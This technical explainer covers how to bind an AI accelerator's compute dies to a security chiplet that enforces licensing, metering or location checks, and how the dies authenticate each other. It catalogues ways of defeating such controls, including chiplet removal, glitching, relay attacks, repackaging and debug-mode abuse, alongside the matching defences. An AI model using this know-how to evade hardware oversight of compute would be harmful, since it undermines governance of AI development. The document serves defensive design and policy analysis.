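# Binding an AI accelerator's compute dies to its security chiplet

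## What is a security chiplet, and why would it need binding to the compute dies?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the repetitive arithmetic of training and running AI models. Manufacturers assemble recent accelerators from several pieces of silicon, called dies, inside one unit, and a die used this way is called a chiplet. The compute dies do all the AI arithmetic. A security chiplet is a small die beside them that holds cryptographic keys and runs a controlling function, such as a licence check, a usage meter or a report of the accelerator's location. Because the dies are separate, whoever holds the accelerator could try to run the compute dies without the security chiplet, or with a different one. Binding prevents this by ensuring that a compute die does no useful work unless its own security chiplet is present and functioning. Chiplets and the cryptography they use are ordinary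 industrial technology, but the idea of giving a chiplet a governance function comes from research and policy proposals.

### The parts of an accelerator package

The package is the assembled unit that a manufacturer solders to a circuit board. Its base is the substrate, a stiff laminate with internal copper wiring that connects the silicon's very fine contacts to the board's coarser ones. Many designs add an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material that sits on the substrate and wires together the dies above it. Other designs use bridges, small pieces of silicon that wire together only the edges of adjacent dies. The compute dies sit on top, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consist of memory dies with vertical connections running through them.

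Graphics processors, from which today's accelerators descend, have combined several dies in one package for about a decade. A conference presentation by AMD (2021) lists its "Fiji" graphics product of 2015 as the first high-volume use of an interposer. Fiji had one large graphics die of 596 square millimetres and 4 gigabytes of HBM. AMD counted 22 dies in the package, because each memory stack contains several. A security chiplet would add one more small die to such a package.

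Manufacturers put the dies this close together to increase bandwidth. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives approximate bandwidths for Nvidia's H100: 3 terabytes per second between the compute die and its HBM, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between accelerators, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the general-purpose connection to the rest of the server. Memory bandwidth inside the package is more than twenty times the PCIe bandwidth, and a component outside the package can directly observe or control only the slower NVLink and PCIe traffic.

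### Keys, signatures and marks in silicon

A root of trust is the component whose keys and first code the rest of the system relies on without checking. When the power comes on, it runs a short program that nobody can alter after manufacture. This program checks the next piece of firmware, the device's low-level software, and starts it only if the check succeeds. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on. A flaw in the root undermines every later check. According to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, roots of trust inside processors have had inconsistent properties, and the industry has supplemented them with separate ones on the motherboard. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* says that with chiplets, the boundary of trust no longer coincides with one piece of silicon, and an attacker may need to compromise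 only one weak chiplet or the link between two.

Suppose both dies hold the same secret number *K*, called a symmetric key. The compute die sends a number *n*, the security chiplet computes a short code from *K* and *n*, and the compute die repeats the calculation and compares the results. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without *K*. The circuits for this are small and fast, but both dies store the key, and an attacker who extracts it from either one can imitate the other. If a manufacturer put the same *K* into every package, an attacker who extracted it from one package could imitate the dies in all of them.

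Digital signatures need no shared secret. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone may hold the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A compute die could store only its partner's public key, so an attacker who read out the entire die still could not forge the partner's answers. The attacker might try to replace the stored public key with their own, so it matters where the key is stored. Signatures take more circuit area and time than symmetric codes, and designers often combine the two. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for links between accelerators, each device uses public-key cryptography to send a symmetric session key, then encrypts the traffic with that key.

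An eavesdropper could record a correct response and replay it later. To prevent this, each challenge includes a nonce, a fresh random number used only once, so an old response won't match a new challenge. The die that sends the challenge needs a reliable source of random numbers, because an attacker who can make it repeat a nonce can reuse the old response. Encryption also uses nonces, but repeating one there creates a different risk. Petrie and Aarne warn that reusing a nonce even once under AES-GCM, a common encryption method, could let an attacker infer the secret key.

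A fuse is a memory bit on a die that a manufacturer can write only once. An ordinary fuse starts as a closed connection, which a strong current breaks. An antifuse starts open, and a high voltage permanently closes it. Fuses are suited to storing data that should not change during the device's life, such as a key or the identity of a partner die. Petrie and Aarne also consider using antifuses to permanently disable a chip after tampering. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through an accelerator that works only with a certain pattern of open and closed bits, and a tamper sensor could then trigger the closing of many at once.

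A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from manufacturing variation instead of storing one. When a chip powers on, each cell of its SRAM, the fast memory on most chips, settles at 0 or 1 depending on microscopic differences between transistors, so the pattern varies from die to die. The die measures its pattern, corrects for cells that waver, and computes a key from the result. When the power is off, there is no stored key for a scanner to find. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key is vulnerable once it has been reconstructed, because it travels over wires and sits in registers, where an attacker with microprobes or a laser might read it.

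### What the governance function would do, and where it could sit

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop of researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. It describes hardware that could issue verifiable reports on a training run, such as the amount of computation it used. Encrypted links could establish which accelerators belong to a cluster and limit how many the operator can connect. The hardware could also report its location. Under "offline licensing", an accelerator would operate only while it had a valid licence.

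The case for binding is strongest when the security chiplet restricts use, because a holder who removes a licence check and no longer fears inspection has an unrestricted accelerator. If the chiplet's job is to report, an inspector can notice that the reports have stopped. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction for protective enclosures. They think evidence of tampering is enough for verifying past use, but for promises about future use they want a response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the rules.

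Petrie and Aarne call the component that would enforce such rules a Guarantee Processor. They compare several places for it.

| Place | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| On the compute die | Direct access to the chip's state; signals that stay inside the die are hard to alter | Outsiders find a proprietary die hard to audit; a deeply integrated design is hard to move to another accelerator |
| Standalone chiplet | A small, dedicated processor is easier to audit and could be open source | A separate part gives attackers something to detach |
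| In the memory stack | Direct access to the workload's data; all leading accelerators need HBM | HBM had little or no programmable logic when Petrie and Aarne wrote |
| In the network controller | On the path of traffic between servers; operators can already swap it for another maker's | Large cloud companies would have to replace their own network hardware and protocols |
| On a management module on the board | Easy to replace with a purpose-built version | Off the main data path, so an attacker can more easily feed it false readings |

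The compute die may already contain suitable processors. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small cores based on the open RISC-V design, some of which run a system processor with access to everything on the chip. Their list does not include the interposer. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) proposes using an active interposer, which has logic circuits as well as wires, as the root of trust for chiplets from suppliers that the system's builder does not fully trust. Because the dies need the interposer's wiring, an attacker could not simply leave it out and would have to substitute another.

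The usual argument for a separate die is that outsiders could audit it, though Petrie and Aarne note that a dedicated block on the compute die could also be open to outside audit. An accelerator is large, and its maker keeps the design as a trade secret. A guarantee processor can be small and slow, and its designers could publish everything, so that outsiders could compare the design with scans of randomly selected chips. Reuse and independent manufacture are clearer reasons to use a chiplet. One design could serve several makes of accelerator. A government that distrusts the accelerator's maker could have the chiplet made elsewhere. It could also ask for several chiplets, made in different factories, to run the same instructions and take a majority vote, but Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised processor might then sabotage the accelerator.

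A chiplet inside the package would still need the accelerator maker's cooperation and would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding integrated hardware to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A security chiplet could hardly be faster, because adding one to a finished package would require rebuilding the package.

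Putting the guarantee processor on a separate chiplet lets an attacker try to separate it from the compute dies, either before or after assembly. When the processor is on the compute die, the factory prints both from the same mask (the pattern for a layer of the chip), so every compute die includes the processor. With a separate chiplet, finished compute dies are stored until assembly, and a thief could divert some of them. After assembly, the holder can try to take the package apart or interfere with the wires between the dies. Petrie and Aarne say that an attacker may find retrofitted hardware easier to decouple than integrated hardware. A chiplet lies between these cases because it is harder to reach than a plug-in card, but its signals leave the silicon. How much the difference matters depends on what an attacker must spend in each case.

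### Binding, genuineness and encryption

Suppose two accelerators of the same model, A and B, each have a compute die and a security chiplet. If A's compute die checks only that the authorised manufacturer made its security chiplet, B's chiplet would pass as well as A's, since both are genuine. The check keeps out counterfeits, but because it does not tie the compute die to one particular chiplet, it does not stop an owner from moving a permissive or compromised chiplet from one package to another.

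Encrypting the link between the dies prevents someone with a probe on the interposer from reading the traffic, and adding authentication prevents them from altering it undetected. But if the compute die also runs without an encrypted session, an attacker can cut the link and keep using the die.

Binding requires more than genuineness or encryption, though designs usually use both. The compute die in A must distinguish its own chiplet from B's. This requires a pairing step, usually at assembly, that records in the dies which partner each must accept. The chiplet must also be physically present, which excludes a genuine one answering over a network from another building. Finally, the compute die must be unable to do useful work without the chiplet. A designer can try to ensure this with a gate, which is a check that blocks a compute die otherwise able to run, or with a dependency, where the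 compute die lacks something it needs until the chiplet supplies it. For example, the compute die's data might have to pass through the chiplet.

### Products and law at the end of 2026

In a white paper on its chiplet technology, AMD (2024) says that one die, called the anchor, serves as the root of trust for the whole package. The anchor also manages power and heat for all the chiplets, handles errors and may manage communication between the dies. The other chiplets can contribute secure start-up, identification and attestation (signed statements about their own state). AMD offers to combine its anchor with accelerator dies from outside companies.

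A compute die that relies on the anchor for power would be unlikely to run without it. That dependence falls short of binding, because another anchor of the same model could presumably replace it. The white paper does not describe pairing individual dies, or indicate that a compute die stays idle until a particular anchor has proved its identity. It is evidence only about AMD, not about what Nvidia, Google and other makers build or document. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, an article that promotes products of the chip-security company Rambus, describes a similar division of labour, in which a "Main Security Chiplet" contains a full root of trust and each of the other chiplets has a lighter one. Binding would need something like the lighter root of trust, because a compute die cannot check its partner without some trusted circuitry of its own.

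US legislators have moved towards requiring security mechanisms in exported AI chips, chiefly because of smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Huizenga then offered a version of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

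That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from 28 June and would require much less than a security chiplet. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits, a reliable company's attestation that all chips are accounted for, and location checks in which a trusted server measures the response to a ping. It also states that it does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would have to assess methods of preventing tampering, including the expected cost of defeating them at scale, and could afterwards require enhanced mechanisms, which might include binding.

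At the start of December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cited unnamed sources who said that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. In the same week Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking where processors are. Such software can help reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it does not stop the compute dies from running wherever they end up.

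## How could someone run the compute dies without their own security chiplet?

An attacker can remove the security chiplet, ignore it, replace it, or start with compute dies that never had one. These attacks need different tools, and a defence against one may not stop another. An attacker may also combine them, for example by removing the original chiplet to fit one from another package.

### Doing without the chiplet

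The most direct way is to detach the chiplet, or to leave it in place and cut its power or connections. Either way, the attacker has to get inside the package without damaging the compute dies. A compute die that runs until it receives a stop signal will then run indefinitely, but the attack gains nothing if the die stays idle until its chiplet has proved its identity.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes a related proposal, which puts thousands of small licence-checking circuits on the compute die itself and keeps the die idle by default. Each circuit has a usage allowance that starts at zero at power-on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls with each operation. Petrie's reason for the idle default is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

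An attacker might instead leave the chiplet working and make the compute die run regardless of the chiplet's answer. They could do this by exploiting a flaw in the compute die's firmware, editing the circuit with a focused ion beam (a tool that can cut and rebuild a chip's wiring), or causing a glitch, a brief disturbance that makes a circuit produce a wrong result. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage glitch during the signature check as the most common physical attack on secure start-up. Petrie also lists an attack that needs no tampering, in which the attacker rewrites a workload to use only the parts of the chip that no check controls.

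To stop all of these attacks, every useful path through the compute die must rely on the chiplet. A check that allows or blocks operation is weaker than a dependency on the chiplet, because an attacker only has to change the check's result. The chiplet's position also matters. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) point out in *2.5D Root of Trust* that a root-of-trust chiplet can monitor only the traffic that reaches it over the network inside the package, so another chiplet may be able to bypass it.

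### Replacing the chiplet

An attacker could substitute a genuine security chiplet from another package. This requires a donor accelerator, perhaps one whose compute dies have failed, and the equipment to move the chiplet. Checking that the chiplet is genuine does not prevent the attack, because the donor chiplet's keys are real. Pairing the compute die with a specific chiplet does prevent it, provided that the attacker cannot rewrite the record of which chiplet the die must accept.

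An attacker could replace the security chiplet with an imitation, a chip that follows the same protocol but approves everything. The imitation needs a key that the compute die will accept. The attacker could extract one from a genuine chiplet, steal one from the manufacturer, or replace the public key stored in the compute die with their own. Authentication works against imitations as long as the secret keys don't leak and the stored public key can't be changed.

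An attack that starts in the factory is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues warn that a root-of-trust chiplet may be compromised if its manufacturer is untrusted. Such a chiplet would pass authentication and pairing, because it would be the one the assembler had recorded. Only an audit of the chiplet's design and manufacture could find the problem.

In a relay attack, a genuine chiplet in another place answers the compute dies. The attacker needs access to the link inside the package and a connection to the distant chiplet. Without pairing, one chiplet on a laboratory bench might answer for many packages. Pairing requires each compute die to get answers from its own chiplet, but a relay could still be worthwhile because the chiplet might stay in a permitted country, where it passes location checks, while its compute dies work somewhere else. To make relaying harder, a designer could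 limit the response time or make the compute die need more data from the chiplet than a relay can carry.

### Getting compute dies outside the pairing

An attacker could also keep the compute dies and discard everything else. They would have to remove the dies undamaged, then build a new package with a suitable interposer and memory. The binding survives only if the compute die itself holds and enforces the pairing record, since a record in the interposer would stay with the old package.

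Williams and colleagues favour using an active interposer as the root of trust, and count it as an advantage that their design needs no changes to the chiplets. But an unmodified compute die has no way to detect a substitute interposer, so an owner who can rebuild the package could replace the original.

A thief could divert compute dies before they are paired, instead of removing them from a package later. The thief would need an insider or poor security at a factory or warehouse, and then someone to package the dies. To stop this, compute dies must stay locked until they are paired, and pairing must require authorisation so that the thief can't pair stolen dies with chiplets of their choice.

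The last route is through test, debug and repair modes. Manufacturers test dies before assembly to avoid putting faulty ones in expensive packages, so they need a way to run a compute die before it has a security chiplet. Engineers use debug ports to read and change a chip's internal state, and a repair process might allow a compute die to be paired with a new security chiplet. An attacker needs access to the port and either the right credentials or a flaw in how the chip checks them. The manufacturer can permanently disable a mode at assembly, or require an authorisation that works on only one die.

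### Two hard cases for the definition

Binding fails if a compute die runs with another package's chiplet, even one that is genuine and behaves correctly. Moving a chiplet from package B to package A does not increase the number of working accelerators, because B loses its chiplet, but the swap may still help an attacker. B's chiplet might have a licence for more computation, a usage meter near zero, or a flaw that the manufacturer fixed in later versions. And if compute dies accept any genuine chiplet, an attacker who extracts the key from one can make imitations that work in every package. Requiring each die's own chiplet confines a compromised chiplet to a single package.

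The definition has a different problem when A's own chiplet is present and working but receives false information. A usage meter might receive too low a count of operations, or a slow clock signal might make a licence last longer. Petrie and Aarne raise a similar concern about a plug-in guarantee processor, which reads the accelerator's memory through several other components. The compute die is still working with its own chiplet, so binding has held, but the governance function has failed.

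False information is clearer to treat as a separate problem because it needs different remedies. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing independent measurements, such as power use and the chip's own performance counters, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them. They also propose an "Interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. An Interlock would make the readings more trustworthy and could also serve as a dependency. Even so, one accelerator's traffic may look like ordinary matrix multiplication, and the purpose of a training run may be apparent only from data moving between accelerators.

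Williams and colleagues propose putting monitors in the interposer, and report an average slowdown of about 4 per cent for one type of monitor on a 64-core processor system. The monitors check which parts of memory each chiplet may use, but do not measure how much training an accelerator has done.

### Who would attack, and with what resources

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three settings for governance hardware: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) explains that an "adversary" can simply be a company trying to evade a regulation. Ordinary commercial security might be enough for an owner with little motive to attack, but CNAS warns that companies do not usually design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection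 for chip licensing may have to withstand even states.

Petrie and Aarne's threat models show how the other two settings differ. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt one breaks them openly. Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as covert. The company would probably involve only a few trusted people, because any employee might report the scheme, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions cheating. A state that wants to appear to comply with a treaty is also covert, but it could assign hundreds of specialists. It might also take part in designing or manufacturing the hardware and plant subtle weaknesses in it. A state that openly abandons a treaty could assign thousands of experts and apply whatever they found to all its accelerators.

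The main attacker Petrie considers is a non-state group with hardware expertise and a large budget, such as a clandestine $1 billion project. The security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If the group spent its whole budget on unlocking 10,000 chips, it would have $100,000 for each, so it could afford a physical attack costing tens of thousands of dollars per chip. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks the chips as a more ambitious case, since the state may have helped to make them and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

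### One device or every device

Large training runs need thousands of accelerators, so a single unlocked one would add almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version trained on 16,000 H100s, and DeepSeek's V3, which trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s over 56 days. One compromised device can be enough to steal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but that is a different goal from gaining unrestricted computation. DeepSeek's run used far fewer chips than Petrie's figure of 10,000, so an attacker with fewer than 10,000 could still do significant training.

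A class break is an attack that, once developed, unlocks every device of a type at little further cost. If an attack costs *F* to develop and *m* to apply to each of *n* devices, the cost per device is *F/n + m*. As an illustration, suppose *F* is $10 million and *m* is $100. Unlocking one device costs slightly over $10 million, but unlocking 10,000 costs $1,100 each. If each device instead needs $30,000 of laboratory work, unlocking 10,000 costs $31,000 each. Because a class break has a low *m*, an attacker with many devices can spend heavily on *F* and still have a low cost per device.

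Class breaks are most likely to come from secrets or flaws that devices share, such as a debug password used on every device, a bug in the start-up program, or a stolen key that authorises new pairings. Petrie and Aarne describe an accelerator that cannot decrypt its firmware after tampering. An attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Petrie recommends that any secrets stored on chips be unique, and that different batches of chips use different authorisation keys, so that one theft exposes fewer devices. A manufacturer can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but not flaws in the start-up program, which cannot be changed.

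Researchers disagree about how well physical attacks scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging more serious because it would affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne think a state might set up a systematic process to disable the mechanism in many accelerators, depending on its equipment, its success rate, and the time and cost of each modification. They believe states can probably defeat the best current protective enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

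Ansari's argument is about fine work on individual circuits. Removing and refitting whole dies is coarser and closer to what packaging factories do every day, so it might scale better. The argument therefore does not show that a separate security chiplet is safe from attack at scale.

### When evidence of tampering deters

CNAS says tamper-evident hardware could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Suppose an owner has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 accelerators, and an inspector examines 300 chosen at random. If each examination would reveal any tampering, the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. If the owner had tampered with only one, the chance would be 3 per cent, but one device matters little. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay on verification between hostile states, proposes that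 the verifier should be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter, a standard these illustrative figures fit.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can choose from all 10,000 accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne note that an owner might report a few altered devices as lost. Smugglers never present their accelerators for inspection, and a government that has openly abandoned a treaty can turn inspectors away. Ansari recommends tamper evidence as the standard for states, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, but this works only if states still admit inspectors. If owners avoid or refuse inspection, binding has to keep the compute dies unusable without anyone ever examining them.

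### Routes and defences

The table compares the eight routes with four defences. "Difficulty of rework" means how hard it is to remove dies from a finished package and fit them again.

| Route | Mutual authentication | Pairing | Dependency | Difficulty of rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Helps if the compute die stays idle without it | Adds nothing | Stops it unless the attacker can supply what is missing | Raises the cost |
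| Ignoring the chiplet | Little help if the attacker can override the result | Little help | Makes it much harder | No help, since no die moves |
| Genuine chiplet from another package | No help | Stops it if the record is secure | Helps if each pair needs something unique | Raises the cost |
| Imitation | Stops it while the keys are secure | Limits an extracted chiplet key to one package | Helps if the imitation cannot supply what is missing | Raises the cost |
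| Relay | Helps if it includes a strict time limit | Stops one chiplet from answering for many packages | Helps if the relay is too slow | Helps if the attacker must open the package to reach the link |
| New package for the compute dies | Helps if the compute die enforces it | Helps if the compute die holds the record | Stops it unless the attacker can supply what is missing | Raises the cost |
| Diversion before pairing | Helps if unpaired dies stay idle | Helps if pairing needs authorisation | Helps if unpaired dies also lack what is missing | No help, since the dies are still loose |
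| Test, debug or repair modes | No help if the mode skips it | No help if the mode can rewrite the record | Helps if the mode cannot supply what is missing | No help |

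## How do the dies prove their identity to each other at start-up?

Shortly after power-on, the two dies exchange a few messages in which each uses a secret key to answer the other's challenge. The compute die should begin useful work only if the security chiplet answers correctly. Engineers have long used such protocols between computers, and a version small enough for a chiplet takes microseconds. Extra measures are needed because a correct answer does not show that the security chiplet is in the same package or that it will remain present after start-up.

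### The first moments after power-on

A chip begins in reset, a state in which its circuits wait for a signal to start. The die with the main root of trust usually leaves reset first, because the other dies depend on it for firmware or permission. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open industry standard for connecting dies inside a package, follows this order. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) describes a "director" chiplet that obtains firmware, for example from an external flash memory, and starts a low-speed network between the dies. The director then sends each of the other chiplets its first piece of replaceable firmware. Those chiplets wait for it, so they do not need their own flash memory.

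If the compute die gets its first firmware from the security chiplet, an imitation chiplet could send firmware that omits the identity check. The compute die must therefore run the check in fixed circuits or in its unalterable start-up program, unless that program verifies a signature on the firmware before running it. In every case, a small part of the compute die must start early while the arithmetic units stay in reset.

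The first messages use a low-speed link because the main link between the dies needs calibration before it can carry data. In UCIe this low-speed link is the sideband, a few extra wires that carry 800 megabits per second in each direction. The slides *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2024) also list slower connections common in electronics, such as I3C at 33 megabits per second and I2C at 400 kilobits per second. If an exchange with certificates totals 4 kilobytes, it would take about 40 microseconds on the sideband, 1 millisecond on I3C and 80 milliseconds on I2C. Any of these would be acceptable once per start-up, but I2C would be slow for frequent checks.

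Before the first exchange, each die needs a secret key, a source of random numbers and a way to recognise its partner. The manufacturer records the last of these when it pairs the dies. The kind of key determines which protocol the dies can use.

### A protocol with a shared key

Let *K* be a secret key that only these two dies hold. The compute die chooses a nonce *a*, and the security chiplet chooses a nonce *b*. MAC(*K*, …) is a message authentication code, a short code that a die computes from *K* and the items listed after it.

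1. The compute die sends *a*.
2. The security chiplet sends *b* and MAC(*K*, "chiplet", *a*, *b*).
3. The compute die calculates the same code and compares the two. If they match, it sends MAC(*K*, "compute", *a*, *b*).
4. The security chiplet checks that second code in the same way.
5. Both dies calculate MAC(*K*, "session", *a*, *b*) and use the result as a temporary key for later messages.

After step 2, the compute die has verified that the sender had *K* and was not replaying an old code. The words "chiplet" and "compute" prevent a reflection attack. Without them, an impostor with no key could send the compute die's own challenge back to it, get the code the die calculates, and return that code as the answer.

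The dies exchange two 128-bit nonces and two 256-bit codes, a total of 768 bits, which takes about 1 microsecond on the sideband. Someone who reads the wires sees the nonces and codes but learns nothing useful about *K*. Designers have to assume that someone will read the wires. *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a tutorial by the UCIe Consortium, which is behind the standard, warns that opening a package exposes the connections between dies and makes messages easier to intercept and change. It therefore requires that secret keys be encrypted whenever they cross between chiplets.

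### A protocol with certificates

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain die. Each die holds its own private key, a certificate from an authority such as the manufacturer, and the authority's public key for checking other certificates. The dies also use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which two parties exchange public values and each calculates the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot feasibly calculate it. The compute die's temporary public value is *A*, and the security chiplet's is *B*.

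1. The compute die sends *a* and *A*.
2. The security chiplet sends *b*, *B*, its certificate, and a signature over *a*, *b*, *A*, *B* and the identities and roles of both dies.
3. The compute die checks the authority's signature on the certificate. It then compares the identity in the certificate with its record of its partner, and uses the certified public key to check the chiplet's signature.
4. If everything is correct, the compute die sends its own certificate and a signature over the same items.
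5. The security chiplet makes the same checks.
6. Each die calculates the shared secret and derives a session key from it.

Without the identity comparison in step 3, the compute die would accept any genuine chiplet. The signatures cover *A* and *B* so that an attacker on the wires cannot substitute their own temporary values and share a key with each die. The dies delete their temporary secrets after use, so an attacker who later extracts the private keys still cannot decrypt a recording of the session.

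This protocol needs signature circuits on both dies and sends more data than the shared-key one, but nothing stored in the compute die would let an attacker imitate the security chiplet.

### Which die has to do the checking

In a simpler protocol, the security chiplet sends a challenge, the compute die answers, and only the chiplet checks the result. This lets the chiplet refuse to serve a counterfeit compute die. But however strong the cryptography, this one-way check doesn't protect against an attacker removing the chiplet, because the compute die doesn't need the chiplet's approval to run.

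To detect removal of the chiplet, the compute die has to challenge it and stay idle until it receives a correct answer. The chiplet also checks the compute die, to protect its own function. A chiplet that meters usage should verify that its readings come from the right accelerator, and one that releases a secret should not release it to a laboratory computer impersonating the compute die.

Secure start-up in industry mostly aims to keep bad components out of a system, so a central authority checks the parts below it. In the design that Semiconductor Engineering describes, the main security chiplet decides whether each other chiplet's identity is acceptable. The smaller roots of trust in those chiplets can support mutual authentication and encrypted sessions, but in many such designs the chiplet's main processor or a separate security manager enables and configures these services. A compute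 die that enforces binding cannot rely on other software to enable its check, because an attacker could leave the check off.

### Session keys and checks while running

Authentication at start-up proves only that the other die was present at that moment. The holder could cut the link a second later. If the compute dies accepted any genuine chiplet, the holder could also start one accelerator, leave it running, and use the same chiplet to start another.

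After start-up, each die adds a code to every message, calculated from the session key, the message and a counter. A device that later takes over the wires cannot produce these codes, and the counter stops it from replaying old messages. But the codes do not help if the compute die keeps running when no messages arrive.

The compute die needs to send the security chiplet a new challenge at regular intervals and treat a missing or incorrect answer as a failure. The interval limits how long the compute die can run after someone disconnects the chiplet. A 128-bit nonce and a 256-bit answer take about half a microsecond to send over the UCIe sideband, so one check per second would use roughly half a millionth of the sideband's capacity. If the chiplet also keeps only one session at a time, using it to start a second accelerator ends its session with the first.

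### SPDM and the UCIe management channel

Companies can already build much of this from standards. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard from DMTF, an industry association, for authenticating devices inside a computer. Version 1.4.0 of the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* is dated 15 May 2025. In SPDM, a requester and a responder first agree on a version and on cryptographic algorithms. The requester then fetches the responder's certificates, sends a challenge with a nonce, and checks the signed reply. It can also ask for signed measurements, which are hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the responder's firmware and settings.

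SPDM also lets the two parties set up an encrypted session, using either certificates or a key they already share. It includes messages for confirming that the other side is still present and for replacing session keys. The responder doesn't have to authenticate the requester, so a design could follow the standard and still check identity in only one direction. The simplest arrangement for binding would make the compute die the requester.

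Some shipped hardware supports SPDM. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in several network products and in the chip for the sixth generation of NVLink. These entries concern whole devices identifying themselves to the system around them, so they are not evidence that dies inside one package authenticate each other. The standard is also changing because quantum computers could break today's common signatures. In June 2025, DMTF and several partner bodies announced that SPDM would support post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers (DMTF, 2025).

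An integrator (the company that combines the dies in a package) could carry SPDM between dies over UCIe's management channel. The consortium's 2023 tutorial includes SPDM in its plan for chiplet management, along with MCTP, another DMTF standard, which carries management messages between components. Version 2.0 of UCIe, released in August 2024, added a common format for management packets, which can travel over the sideband or the main link. Das Sharma's white paper *UCIe 2.0 Specification* describes one management element that acts as both the director and the root of trust for management. It mentions security mechanisms suited to each function but does not describe an authentication protocol or name SPDM.

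Version 2.0 makes these management features optional. According to Das Sharma's slides, a chiplet without them falls outside the management network. A compute die can therefore comply with UCIe without having such a channel to its security chiplet. An accelerator maker may also use a private connection instead of UCIe. The slides list AMD, Google and Nvidia among the consortium's members, but membership does not show which products use the standard.

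UCIe 3.0, released in August 2025, extended the reach of a sideband-only link from 25 to 100 millimetres. According to *Driving the Future of Automotive Compute with UCIe* (Chavali and Sousa, 2026), this makes it practical to connect the director directly to every chiplet, for better management and security. No other chiplet then has to forward the messages, so none can delay or discard them.

UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* summarises the most relevant addition, a later change notice, but doesn't date it. The notice gives each chiplet a "Chiplet Trust Agent", a hardened module for security services. A "Security Director" and the trust agents derive keys for use between them, and the director uses symmetric cryptography to verify each chiplet's state at start-up and during operation. The notice also defines lifecycle states such as manufacturing, field operation and failure analysis, and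 standardises control over test and debug access.

In the consortium's summary, the director checks the chiplets. If the director is the security chiplet, this check does not prevent its removal. But the key derivation should leave both sides with key material that works for checks in either direction, so a designer could have the compute die check the director too, with little extra work. The table compares what UCIe's public material describes with what a binding design would still need.

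| Matter | Described in public UCIe material | Still to be settled for binding |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Management packets on the sideband or main link | Whether the compute die includes the optional management features |
| Leading die | A director starts the network and supplies the first firmware | Whether the security chiplet is the director |
| Authentication | The Security Director verifies the state of each chiplet | Whether the compute die verifies the director |
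| Partner | The director and trust agents derive keys for use between them | Whether the compute die accepts only one particular director |
| Checks while running | The director can repeat its verification | Whether the compute die demands regular answers |
| Response time | Time limits for starting links and sending urgent signals | A limit strict enough to detect a distant partner |

The consortium's publications differ on what can trigger an emergency shutdown. *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures* (Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter, 2025), a post on the consortium's website, describes it as a response to a chiplet that "behaves suspiciously". The presentations by Das Sharma (2025) and by Chavali and Sousa describe it only as protection against overheating. The presentations explain the mechanism in much more detail, so the post is weak evidence that UCIe stops an accelerator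 after failed authentication.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also write that paired chiplets must bring up their link within milliseconds, or it times out. One purpose of the timeout is to keep a chiplet from waiting forever for a partner that is still completing a security check. A slow authentication protocol might therefore have to finish on a separate management link before the dies start the main one.

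### Research schemes and their numbers

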